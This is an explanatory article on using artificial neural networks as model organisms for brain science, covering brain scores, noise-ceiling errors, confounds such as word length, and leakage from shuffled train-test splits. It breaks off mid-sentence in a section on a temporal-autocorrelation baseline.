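# Artificial neural networks as model organisms for brain science, and neuroscience methods applied to artificial networks

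## Brains, artificial networks and the idea of a model organism

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected elements, loosely based on the neurons of a brain. Neuroscientists have used such networks as stand-ins for brains since the 1980s, and far more often since the 2010s, when engineers learned to build networks that recognise objects in photographs. They compare activity inside a network with recordings from people and animals, try out experiments on the network first, and use it to study why brains are organised as they are. Researchers also study how artificial networks work by recording from their parts one at a time and disabling some of them, as physiologists have long done with animals. Much of this work borrows the idea of a model organism from biology, which raises the question of what researchers can learn about one system by studying another.

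### Units, weights and training

Each unit in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With that function, a unit with weights of 1 and −0.3 and a bias of 0.2 has an activation of 0.1 when its inputs are 0.5 and 2. If the second input rises to 3, the activation drops to zero. The weights correspond to synapses, the junctions through which one neuron excites or inhibits another.

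Engineers arrange units in layers. In the simplest design, each layer receives input only from the layer before it. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) starts from this design. The activations in each layer are given by r(l) = f(W(l) r(l−1) + b(l)), where r(l) is the list of activations in layer l, W(l) the table of weights leading into that layer, b(l) its biases and f the nonlinear function. AlexNet, which in 2012 showed how well this kind of network could sort photographs, has eight layers and 60 million weights and biases, and current language models are far larger.

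Training sets these numbers, starting from random weights. The network receives an example, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and produces an output. A loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer, and an algorithm then shifts every weight and bias slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The rule is Δθ = −η ∂L/∂θ, where θ is any weight or bias, L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. In a network with a single layer of weights and a squared-error loss, the change in a weight is proportional to the error at the output multiplied by the activity of the input. Deeper networks need backpropagation, which carries information about the error backwards through the layers, using the weights of connections further downstream to calculate the changes at each layer. A synapse has no evident access to those weights, so exact backpropagation is biologically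 unrealistic, as Yang and Wang note. The brain therefore probably acquired any features it shares with a trained network through a different process.

For neuroscience, the important choice is the task a network is trained to do. Engineers train a vision network to name objects and a language model to predict the next word of a text. Neuroscientists call these networks task-optimised. Because their training uses no brain recordings, any later resemblance to a brain is interesting.

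### What neuroscientists can record

Researchers can observe much less of a brain than of an artificial network, and each method shows something different. Electrophysiology records individual electrical impulses with fine electrodes placed beside or inside neurons. It can distinguish single cells and events milliseconds apart, but it reaches only a tiny sample of neurons and requires surgery, so most of this work uses animals. A neuron's tuning curve plots its response against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar on a screen.

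Most recordings from people are coarser. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by several seconds. Each measurement covers a cube of tissue a few millimetres across, which holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electrocorticography (ECoG) records voltage from electrodes on the exposed surface of the brain, nearly always in epilepsy patients whose surgeons need the electrodes there anyway. It has millisecond timing but covers only the areas where the surgeons placed electrodes. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head to detect the faint magnetic fields that arise when many neurons are active together. Its timing is as good as ECoG's, but it locates activity poorly. Any claim that a network "predicts the brain" refers to one of these signals.

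This research refers constantly to two parts of the brain, V1 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Visual signals reach the cortex at V1, at the back of the head, and the pathway for recognising objects runs from there through areas V2 and V4 to IT. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the 1950s that certain cells in V1 respond to edges at a particular place in the visual field. Neurons further along the pathway respond to larger regions and more complex shapes, and changes in an object's appearance affect them less (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*). Networks trained on objects show a similar order, with early layers that resemble early visual cortex and higher layers that resemble IT (*Cognitive computational neuroscience*, 2018).

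The other is the language network, a set of areas in the left temporal and frontal lobes that support language. In a statement for *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), Evelina Fedorenko, an MIT neuroscientist whose group has mapped the network for two decades, describes it as separate from the brain's systems for knowledge and reasoning. Part of the evidence comes from patients with brain damage. A lesion, the removal or silencing of part of a system, shows which abilities fail without that part.

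### Problem, algorithm, implementation

An artificial network can resemble a brain in some respects and not in others. Neuroscientists usually sort these respects into three levels, a scheme they credit to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the steps and internal representations it uses to solve the problem, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the steps.

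A computer chip is a clear example because engineers understand it at every level. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes one in detail. Suppose a chip has to add the numbers in two registers, which are small internal stores. The problem is addition. The algorithm works through the binary digits from right to left, adding each pair and carrying a one where necessary, so 011 plus 001 (three plus one) gives 100. The implementation is a set of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

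Two systems can match at one level and differ at another. A schoolchild with a pencil can add using the same algorithm as a chip, while a chip that looked up every sum in a stored table would solve the same problem by a different algorithm, and its answers alone would not reveal this. Much of the dispute about artificial networks concerns which levels they share with brains. A network that names objects as accurately as a monkey does has matched the monkey on the problem. Their implementations plainly differ, since a unit is a weighted sum and a neuron is a living cell with ion channels and its own chemistry. Neuroscientists would most like to know whether the algorithm is the same, and accuracy doesn't settle that. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) argue in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* that for language it is not. In their view,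 what the models do looks superficially like human language but works differently, because children learn by interacting with other people through several senses, while the models depend on vastly greater quantities of text.

### What makes an organism a model

Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, define model organisms in general terms as non-human species that biologists study extensively in the hope that the results will apply to other organisms, particularly more complex ones. Model organisms such as fruit flies and mice are also easy to breed and to keep in large numbers. Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish two things that a researcher has to specify: the representational target, which is the phenomenon under study, and the representational scope, which is the range of organisms to which the findings should extend. When a physiologist uses a frog to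 learn how mammals breathe, respiration is the target and mammals are the scope.

Ankeny and Leonelli want to reserve the term "model organism" for a standardised species that a whole community studies from many sides, as an intact organism, in order to make comparisons across species. They call everything else in the laboratory an experimental organism. Working biologists are less strict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) follows them. It counts any organism that serves as a source of claims about something else, and labels cases that meet only that condition "minimal". Artificial networks are candidates in this minimal sense. In their case, a model organism is a system that researchers study in place of another because it is easier to access and because they expect it to share the relevant mechanisms, without which studying it would give no knowledge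 of the brain.

Scientists also use "model" for a theoretical description, such as a set of equations. In the 1920s the mathematician Vito Volterra wrote two equations for the numbers of predatory fish and their prey. He left out nearly everything about real fish except that more predators slow the growth of the prey population and more prey speeds the growth of the predator population. The equations implied that heavy fishing favours the prey. This fitted the catches from the Adriatic, where predators had increased relative to prey while the First World War kept the boats in port. Volterra knew what his model contained because he had specified it himself. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, contrast this with the fruit fly, which Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students first collected from windowsills and backyards. Nobody had specified the fly's mechanisms, so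 researchers had to discover them.

### Pretrained networks: hypothesis or organism?

A trained network is a human product, like Volterra's equations, so one might expect it to belong with them. Mariya Toneva, who studies language models alongside brain recordings, puts it with the fly. A traditional computational model, argues Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, starts from a hypothesis: researchers specify the mechanisms that they believe to be important and test whether these explain the observations. A pretrained network, one that engineers have already trained for purposes of their own, arrives with mechanisms that emerged in training. The neuroscientists who pick it up did not design those mechanisms and often do not know what they are. They first have to discover what the network computes, then disturb it and test what follows, and only then can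 they say how its computations relate to the brain's. (Toneva would also change the organism where it fits badly, through further training on brain recordings, or "brain-tuning".)

Toneva's distinction affects how to interpret a good fit to data. A model that embodies a hypothesis supports that hypothesis when it predicts the recordings, but a pretrained network that predicts the same recordings gives little support to any particular hypothesis about mechanism until somebody finds out what inside the network made its predictions accurate.

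Cognitive scientists had discussed similar ideas before. *Networks and Theories* (1991) argued that networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they may help people develop theories. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) contrasts networks with cognitive process models, whose authors state the building blocks more explicitly, and proposes testing networks in the laboratory like human participants.

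However, the distinction is less sharp than Toneva's essay suggests. Researchers who train their own networks choose the task, the architecture and the training data, and each choice can express a hypothesis, for instance that a brain area is organised as it is because it has to recognise objects. Such a network is partly a hypothesis about the problem the brain solves, but the algorithm it learns is still unknown and has to be investigated, as it would be in an organism. Toneva's description fits fairly well for a language model that a company trained to be useful, because even the choice of task was not based on neuroscience.

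### What a network offers, and what it lacks

Artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than animals. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers can measure the activity of every unit in response to any input, read every connection, and silence any unit exactly. Researchers can also know every stimulus the network has ever received, and no neuroscientist has such complete access to a mouse. Any laboratory can download an identical copy of a published network, so networks are better standardised than rodents, even after a century of inbreeding. These advantages are lost when a company keeps its weights private, as the makers of many of the strongest models do. Networks are also attractive for studying language, which no animal other than humans has. Fedorenko argues that the lack of a model organism has held back research on the mechanisms of language, and that language models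 such as GPT-2 are now a candidate.

Artificial networks share no ancestry with animals. Morgan could extend his results from flies to cats and pigeons because sexual species inherited their basic genetic machinery from common ancestors, and machinery so basic seldom changes. Levy and Currie regard shared ancestry as a characteristic justification for work on model organisms, and one that is special to biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, without a common evolutionary history, it is unclear what deep networks represent. This slightly misplaces the difficulty, which is the lack of a reason to believe that a finding in a network carries over to brains. A researcher can easily name a target and a scope for a network, such as object recognition in primates.

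Evidence other than shared ancestry can justify generalising from one system to another. The encyclopedia reports a proposal to class deep networks as "Krogh organisms", named after the physiologist August Krogh. Biologists choose these species because an unusual feature makes one problem easy to study, and they don't usually generalise from them. The standard example is the squid, whose giant nerve fibre is large enough for delicate electrical work. But the squid is an encouraging precedent for generalising. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out in the squid how the flow of sodium and potassium produces a nerve impulse, and in 1952 they suggested that the mechanism was general. According to Levy and Currie, their evidence for this was circumstantial: changes in sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans, mammalian hearts and even algae. Physiologists had already established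 this broad likeness, which made the specific finding likely to hold elsewhere. For artificial networks, the corresponding evidence would have to be a likeness between network activity and brain recordings, and the inference depends on how much likeness there is and of what kind.

Shared tasks may also justify applying findings about artificial networks to brains. Evolution shaped brains to perform certain tasks, training shapes networks to perform some of the same ones, and similar demands may produce similar solutions. Biologists call the independent appearance of a trait in separate lineages homoplasy. Wings, for example, evolved separately in birds and bats, and although both kinds are subject to the same aerodynamics, their skeletons are quite different. A shared task therefore justifies transferring findings about the features any solution must have, but little else.

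Some uses of networks need no warrant of this kind. If a network only suggests a hypothesis that a neuroscientist then tests in a brain, the evidence comes from the brain. Levy and Currie describe an organism used this way as "a guide for what to look for" rather than a stand-in. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) similarly allows that a network's mechanisms may yield theoretical insight even if they differ from those of the brain.

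### One phrase with three uses, one word with two meanings

Researchers use "model organism" in three ways, each involving a different inference. Neuroscientists who call a language model a model organism want to learn about brains. Jonas and Kording called their microprocessor one in order to test the methods of neuroscience on a machine whose workings engineers already knew, and their argument does not depend on the chip sharing the brain's mechanisms. In AI safety, model organisms are language models that researchers deliberately train "to exhibit undesired or unnatural behaviours" (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026, *The Model Organism Lottery*), so that they can study those behaviours and try out methods for detecting them. These models stand in for other AI models rather than for brains.

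"Alignment" causes worse confusion. In AI safety it means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In computational neuroscience it means similarity between a network's activations and brain recordings. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, report "brain alignment" as a measure of how well speech models predict fMRI responses, and *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* uses the verb in the same way. Similarly, the "brain misalignment" in the subtitle of *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) means a poor match to brain recordings. Neither property implies the other. A network could predict recordings from the language areas very well and still pursue goals that nobody intended. It is safest to keep "alignment" for goals and to call the match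 to recordings "brain similarity", or a "brain score" when it is given as a number.

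## Predicting neural recordings from network activations

Most of the evidence that artificial networks resemble brains comes from testing how well a network's activations predict neural recordings. Neuroscientists show a person or an animal a set of stimuli, feed the same stimuli to a network, and fit a map from the network's activations to the recorded responses. This map is called an encoding model. Its accuracy on new stimuli, corrected for noise in the recordings, is the network's brain score.

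### Computing a brain score

The first step is to reduce the recordings to numbers. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024) showed two macaques greyscale photographs for 120 milliseconds each. They counted the impulses that single neurons in V4 fired between 70 and 160 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, which gave one number per neuron per image. The monkeys saw about 10,000 images once and another 75 images 40 to 55 times each. The researchers used the large set to fit the map, which benefits from variety, and the small set to test it, because averaging over many presentations removes most of the noise. They also ran the same images through a network and took each unit's activation, which gave one number per unit per image.

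Experimenters usually pick one layer of a network to represent each brain area. If they picked the layer that scored best on the test stimuli, its score would partly reflect luck. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, avoid this by choosing the layer with training stimuli alone. They divide these stimuli into five parts, fit a map on four, check it on the fifth, and repeat until they have checked it on every part. The layer with the best average across subjects then represents that area in all later analyses. The chosen layers usually follow the order of the visual pathway. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, for example, earlier layers fitted V4 best and later layers fitted IT best.

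Next comes the map itself. For each neuron, the predicted response to a stimulus is w·z + b: the activations z in the chosen layer, each multiplied by its own weight in w, plus a constant b. Ridge regression finds the weights and the constant that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ − b)² + k‖w‖²

where i runs over the training stimuli, yᵢ is the recorded response to stimulus i, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and k is a number of zero or more. The network's own weights stay as they were.

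The first term measures the error of the predictions, and the second penalises large weights. The penalty matters because a layer can have far more units than the experiment has stimuli. To compare layers, Gokce and colleagues compress each one to 30,000 numbers per image, and their smallest dataset has 135 images. With so many weights, countless settings would fit the training responses exactly, including their noise, and most would predict new responses badly. For a single unit, once the means have been subtracted, the solution is w = Σzy / (Σz² + k). If Σzy is 8 and Σz² is 10, the weight is 0.8 without a penalty and 0.4 when k is 10. Experimenters try a range of values for k and keep the one that best predicts training stimuli left out of the fit.

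Researchers keep the map from a layer's activations to a neuron's responses linear because a sufficiently flexible map could compute those responses from almost any description of an image, even the raw pixels. Accurate predictions would then be due to the map rather than the layer. A linear map can only weight and add the layer's activations.

The experimenters then apply the map to the test stimuli and correlate its predictions with the recorded responses. Suppose the median correlation across a set of IT recording sites is 0.50. Even a perfect model of how IT responds to images would have a correlation below 1, because a neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best correlation any model could reach. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) cites a ceiling of 0.82 for one set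 of IT recordings. Dividing the median correlation by that ceiling gives a brain score of 0.50 / 0.82 = 0.61.

Some papers instead report the share of explainable variance, which is roughly the square of this number, so the same fit can appear as 0.61 in one paper and about 37% in another.

### Comparing representations without a fitted map

Fitting thousands of weights takes a lot of data. Representational similarity analysis avoids this fitting by comparing which stimuli the brain and the network represent as similar. For every pair of stimuli, the experimenter calculates how much the brain's two response patterns differ, commonly as one minus their correlation. The results form a table with a row and a column for each stimulus, called the representational dissimilarity matrix. The same calculation on a network layer's activations gives a second table of the same size, however many units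 the layer has. The score is the correlation between the two tables.

Suppose the brain's responses to a cat and a dog differ by 0.2, to a cat and a car by 0.9, and to a dog and a car by 0.8. If the network's activations differ by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 for the same pairs, the pairs fall in the same order, and the rank correlation between the two sets of differences is 1. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, made this comparison with 96 images, which form 4,560 pairs. They chose the method because their models had from 99 to 2.9 million units, and it let them test every model on a single set of images.

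The drawback of representational similarity analysis is that it does not reweight a layer's units. If a layer had all the features that IT has but in different proportions, it would score poorly, even though a linear map would correct the proportions. The method also assumes that the few hundred measured responses preserve the distances between activity patterns in the whole population of neurons.

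### Early results in vision, hearing and language

Before 2014, neuroscientists had fairly accurate models of V1 but not of V4 or IT. For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques viewed 5,760 images. Each image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as chairs or faces, against an unrelated background and often at an unusual size or angle. The team also generated thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. They measured how accurately a classifier could name the category from each network's outputs and how well those outputs predicted IT responses.

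More accurate networks were also better at predicting responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT). The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly drawn settings and 0.78 among networks whose settings an algorithm had tuned for accuracy. The most accurate networks predicted IT as well as networks that the experimenters had selected for predicting IT, although tuning for accuracy used no neural data.

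Yamins and colleagues then searched for a more accurate network, using different objects and backgrounds from those in the test, and found one with four layers. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its third layer explained 51.7% in V4. As a control, they tested a hypothetical model given the correct category label for every image. It explained significantly less variance than the network in IT and almost none in V4, so correct categorization alone could not account for the network's success.

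Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte found a similar result with their tables of dissimilarities. They compared human fMRI responses with AlexNet and with 27 older models, most of them not trained on labelled images. AlexNet's correlation with IT rose from 0.03 at its first layer to 0.24 at its seventh, just below the noise ceiling, which lay between 0.26 and 0.48. A combination of all the older models reached 0.17. AlexNet's main fault was that it grouped images by category less strongly than IT does. Human IT, for instance, responds similarly to human and animal faces even when they look different. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte added combinations of AlexNet's features that separated animate from inanimate things, faces from other objects and bodies from other objects, then adjusted the weight of each layer. This raised the correlation to 0.38, within the range of the ceiling. The same procedure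 did not improve the older models' correlation.

They concluded that a model of IT probably needs training on large sets of labelled images. More recent networks make this doubtful. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and Gokce and colleagues found that its brain scores are comparable to those of other large vision networks, though they measured these scores with linear maps.

Networks were more useful for studying hearing, because researchers still disagreed about whether the human auditory cortex works in successive stages. Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), in *A task-optimized neural network replicates human auditory behavior, predicts brain responses*, trained a twelve-layer network on two tasks: identifying which of 587 words came in the middle of a two-second clip, and which of 41 genres a piece of music belonged to. They used it to predict fMRI responses in eight listeners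 to 165 everyday sounds, most of them neither speech nor music. The network explained 69.9% of the variance in the auditory cortex, after correction for noise, compared with 55.1% for the standard model, a bank of filters tuned to patterns of frequency and time. The same network with random weights did worse than the filters. Across 798 networks at various stages of training, task performance again correlated with how well the networks predicted brain responses, at 0.87 for words and 0.85 for genres.

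Intermediate layers best predicted the primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted the areas around it. Kell and colleagues took this as evidence that the areas form successive stages. The pattern held when they left out speech and music, but disappeared when the network's weights were random. But matching layers to areas is weaker evidence of a hierarchy than it appears. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks on fMRI responses from V1 to V4, where the order of the areas is well established. A network that predicted all four areas through a single branch learned a hierarchy, but a network with a separate branch for each area did not, so accurate prediction does not require a hierarchy.

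The highest scores came from language models. Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 of them on three sets of recordings from the brain's language network. In one, people read short passages during fMRI; in another, epilepsy patients with ECoG electrodes read sentences word by word; and in the third, people listened to five-minute stories during fMRI. GPT2-xl came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages and the sentences and reached 32% on the stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores (r = 0.44), but skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, was not related to their scores. Schrimpf and colleagues inferred that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction.

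Their own data give reasons for caution, and a later reanalysis gives more. The noise ceilings were only 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. A score of nearly 100% on the sentences therefore means a correlation of about 0.17 with the recordings. GPT2-xl also averaged about 51% of the ceiling with random weights, so a large part of the trained model's score cannot come from learning to predict the next word.

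### How errors in the noise ceiling distort scores

When ceilings are this low, small errors in estimating them have large effects. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, analysed the common methods mathematically and tested them on simulated recordings with known ceilings. In the simplest case, each response is a fixed signal plus independent noise. If the signal has variance s across stimuli, the noise has variance e, and the experimenter averages n presentations, the ceiling is √(s / (s + e/n)). When the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the ceiling is 0.45 for a single presentation, 0.71 for four and 0.89 for sixteen.

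Because s and e are unknown in a real brain, experimenters estimate the ceiling from repeated presentations. A common method is to split the presentations into two halves, average each half, and correlate the averages. This correlation, r, understates the ceiling because both averages contain noise, and each contains more than the average of all the presentations. The corrected ceiling is √(2r / (1 + r)), which is 0.82 when r is 0.50. Maier and colleagues describe a common mistake that amounts to leaving out the square root. In this example, it would lower the ceiling to 0.67 and raise the score in the earlier worked case from 0.61 to 0.75.

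A subtler error arises when the repetitions come from different people, as in most experiments with films and stories. The standard estimators count stable differences in people's brain anatomy and organisation as noise, but an encoding model can predict these differences because experimenters usually fit a separate map for each person. The estimated ceiling is then too low and the scores are too high. The same can happen within one person if responses change between sessions or as the stimuli become familiar.

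For their language data, Schrimpf and colleagues instead predicted each person's responses from those of other people, using larger and larger groups, and extrapolated the accuracy to an infinitely large group. Maier and colleagues, including Schrimpf, now find that this method can also underestimate the ceiling. The extrapolation assumes that accuracy levels off quickly, and it does not account for the error that comes from fitting many predictors to a limited recording. Maier and colleagues suggest this may be why published scores so often exceed the ceiling, which would be impossible if the ceiling were right.

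Slow drifts common to several presentations can also look like signal, which raises the noise ceiling and lowers the scores measured against it.

When an experimenter can establish only a lower bound on the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the uncorrected correlation to the correlation divided by the bound, capped at 1. For GPT2-xl on the passages, that interval would be about 0.32 to 1. The claim that a model explains nearly everything explainable in the language network depends on the top end of this very wide range. Maier and colleagues did not test language recordings, so the size of the error there is unknown.

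### What raises a brain score now

The early studies suggested that networks that are better at their task also predict the brain better. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested how far this relationship holds. They trained more than 600 networks to classify images, varying the architecture, the size and the number of images, and scored them on benchmarks from the public platform Brain-Score. The V4 and IT benchmarks involve fitting a linear map on 90% of 2,560 images, testing it on the remaining 10%, and repeating this ten times. Another benchmark measures behavioural similarity, the extent to which a network confuses the same objects as primates do.

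Behavioural similarity increased more than neural similarity as networks were trained with more computation. The average score for the brain areas followed the curve S = 0.48 − 0.55C^−0.16, where C is the computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations. Behavioural similarity followed S = 1 − 1.4C^−0.06. According to these curves, an increase from 10^18 to 10^20 operations raises the neural score only from 0.39 to 0.44 but behavioural similarity from 0.30 to 0.47. Networks thus came to make more of the same mistakes as primates, while their activations became only slightly better at predicting neurons. The behavioural curve has no plateau below 1, but reaching 0.9 would take about 10^32 operations, far more than any training run so far has used.

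Gokce and colleagues extended this work in 2026 to eight datasets, covering electrode recordings from macaques and fMRI, MEG and EEG from people. (EEG, or electroencephalography, records voltage from the scalp.) They again tested over 600 vision models, and fitted the scores with the curve

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^−α

where X is the number of training images, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. E is the plateau, A sets how far below it small networks begin, and α sets how quickly they approach it. The term 10^λ keeps the curve nearly flat while X is small, because some architectures need a good deal of training before their scores rise at all. Once X is well beyond that range, each tenfold increase multiplies the remaining gap by 10^−α. If α is 0.16, as in the earlier curve for brain areas, each tenfold increase closes about 31% of the gap that is left.

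The first finding is that the gains from pretraining level off in all four kinds of recording. Adding images helps more than adding parameters. Architecture matters mainly when training data are scarce. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections inspired by the visual system, does well after very little training, but vision transformers overtake it when trained on enough images. Large networks with quite different designs end up with similar scores, much as *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reported for human IT.

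Brain-tuning improves predictions a little further. Gokce and colleagues alternated batches of neural data with batches of ordinary labelled images, so that the network would keep its ability to classify. Tuning on one dataset usually improved predictions on the others, even across recording methods, but by no more than about 0.01 to 0.02. Gokce and colleagues call these improvements "moderate", which overstates them. For a small vision transformer, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at naming objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Two convolutional networks gained almost nothing. The benefit grew with the amount of neural data and had not levelled off, except in one noisy EEG dataset where tuning made the scores slightly worse.

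The largest gains came from fitting the map with more neural data. Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of stimuli, with the network itself unchanged. For four of the datasets, the fitted curves level off only at a perfect score of 1, although this extrapolates well beyond the data. For the largest sets of electrode and fMRI recordings, they level off at about 0.9 and 0.8. A map that shared most of its parameters across subjects also raised the average score from 0.516 to 0.527 with less than a tenth as many parameters, though it did worse than separate linear maps on MEG.

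This third finding suggests that the maps may account for part of the shortfall at the 0.48 plateau. Gokce and Schrimpf concluded in 2025 that larger networks of the current kind would not give better models of the visual pathway, but they fitted their maps on a few thousand images at most, and on only a few hundred for V1 and V2. The finding also means that a brain score depends on how many stimuli the experimenters could show, so comparing scores from different datasets is a poor way to judge which brain area networks resemble most.

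The training task matters as well as the amount of training. Cadena and colleagues compared 23 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks. V4 neurons responded most like the networks trained to classify scenes and objects, with correlations of about 0.41, while networks trained to find edges or key points in a flat image predicted V4 no better than one with random weights. Networks trained on many different tasks predicted V1 almost equally well. Even the best network explained only 12.5% of the explainable variance in V4. Yamins and colleagues had reported 51.7% ten years earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier study used different images and electrodes that picked up several cells at once, whereas Cadena and colleagues isolated single neurons.

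Pretraining on a task has been less successful outside the pathway for recognising objects. In *STSBench*, Trepka, Xia and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,244 neurons in macaque MT and MST, two brain areas that process motion, during thousands of video clips lasting a fifth of a second each. Networks they trained directly on the recordings predicted the neurons' responses better than networks pretrained to estimate the viewer's own movement, a task that earlier researchers had proposed as the main purpose of these areas.

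## Networks that predict the brain for the wrong reasons

Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to stories, even though the auditory cortex processes sound. Toneva traces this result to word length. Words with more letters usually contain more speech sounds. The auditory cortex responds to the sounds, and the models' activations vary with the number of letters, so an encoding model can use the number of letters to predict the response to the sounds. When Toneva and her collaborators disrupted a model's information about word length, the model stopped predicting activity in the auditory cortex.

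Word length is a confound in this case. A confound is a property of the stimulus or the recording that both the network's activations and the brain's responses vary with, even without any shared computation. Brain scores are vulnerable to confounds because fitting an encoding model gives weight to anything in the activations that reduces the error. Toneva adds that her group noticed this confound only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In a less familiar brain area, researchers might have mistaken the same correlation for a discovery.

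### Subtracting word length from a network

In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023), Oota, Çelik, Toneva and colleagues tested for such a confound using fMRI recordings of six people who had both read and listened to the same stories. They counted the letters in the text that accompanied each two-second scan and fitted a ridge regression that predicted a language model's activations from this count. They then subtracted the prediction from each activation, leaving z − θL, where z is the activation, L the letter count and θ the fitted weight. They fitted a new encoding model to predict the recordings from these remainders and compared its score with the original model's. The subtraction removes only linear traces of the letter count, which is enough because a linear encoding model could not have used any others.

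During listening, the text models' predictions of early auditory areas depended almost entirely on simple features of the text. Removing the letter count alone lowered the score by more than 30%, and removing the number of words alone lowered it by more than 25%. Toneva's account, in which the prediction vanished, therefore fits the whole set of text features better than word length alone. In the language areas, the text models kept most of their score after the subtraction. Models trained on recorded speech still predicted the auditory cortex after the subtraction, but their predictions of the language areas fell to chance. Both kinds of model had scored well in the language areas before the subtraction, so no one could tell from those scores alone that the speech models' success there came from simple features.

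Subtraction can also remove too much, because it takes out everything that correlates with the chosen feature. When Oota and colleagues removed pairs of adjacent speech sounds from a text model, its score in the language areas fell by 20–40%. They suggest this happened because such pairs identify many short words. A drop in the score can therefore mean that the control removed real information about language along with the confound.

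### How neighbouring recordings leak into the test

Other confounds come from the recording. Brain signals a few seconds apart tend to be similar, partly because blood oxygen changes slowly and partly because attention, movement and the equipment drift over minutes. This similarity, called autocorrelation, can make the test set less independent of the training set.

Suppose people in a scanner read short passages, one sentence at a time. A contiguous split holds out whole passages for testing. A shuffled split assigns individual sentences to the training or test set at random, so the second sentence of a passage may be in the test set while the first and third are in the training set. The test sentence is new, but the encoding model has already been fitted to brain responses from a few seconds before and after it.

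A small example shows the effect. Say that slow drift puts a voxel (one of the small cubes of tissue that fMRI measures) at a different level during each of three passages:

| Passage | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| C | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Now take a "model" that contains only which passage each sentence belongs to. If the experimenter holds out the second sentence of each passage, the model can predict its value from the average of the other three sentences in that passage. The predictions are 2.1, 5.0 and 3.1, and the true values are 1.8, 5.2 and 2.9, a correlation above 0.99. If the experimenter instead holds out all of passage B, the model has no data on that passage. It can do no better than predict the average of A and C, about 2.5, for all four sentences, which explains none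 of the differences between them.

The leak also occurs in real recordings. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (*LITcoder*, 2025) compared ways of splitting two fMRI datasets of people listening to stories. Shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores than contiguous ones, and discarding the samples next to each boundary as well lowered scores further. Maier and colleagues likewise recommend leaving a gap between training and test blocks longer than the autocorrelation lasts. They also advise filtering the two sets separately, because the filters that remove slow drift spread information across time points.

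### A baseline that encodes only closeness in time

The most cited study of this kind, Schrimpf and colleagues' 2021 comparison of 43 language models, used shuffled splits. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same three datasets to find out how much the shuffling mattered, in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* (2026). Ten people read passages in one dataset, five read separate sentences in another, and five listened to stories in the third.

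They built a baseline called OASM, for "orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model", which contains no information about words, grammar or meaning. It has one column for every stimulus in the dataset. Each stimulus has its highest value in its own column and smaller values in the columns of its neighbours within the same passage, sentence or story. For example, the second sentence of a four-sentence passage might have the values 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in that passage's columns, and 0 in all the others.

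With shuffled splits, OASM predicted the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. GPT2-XL was not significantly better in any of them with any of the three methods the researchers used to extract its activations.

Two models can score equally well by predicting different parts of the signal, so Hadidi and colleagues also measured the overlap. They fitted an encoding model to OASM and GPT2-XL together and calculated

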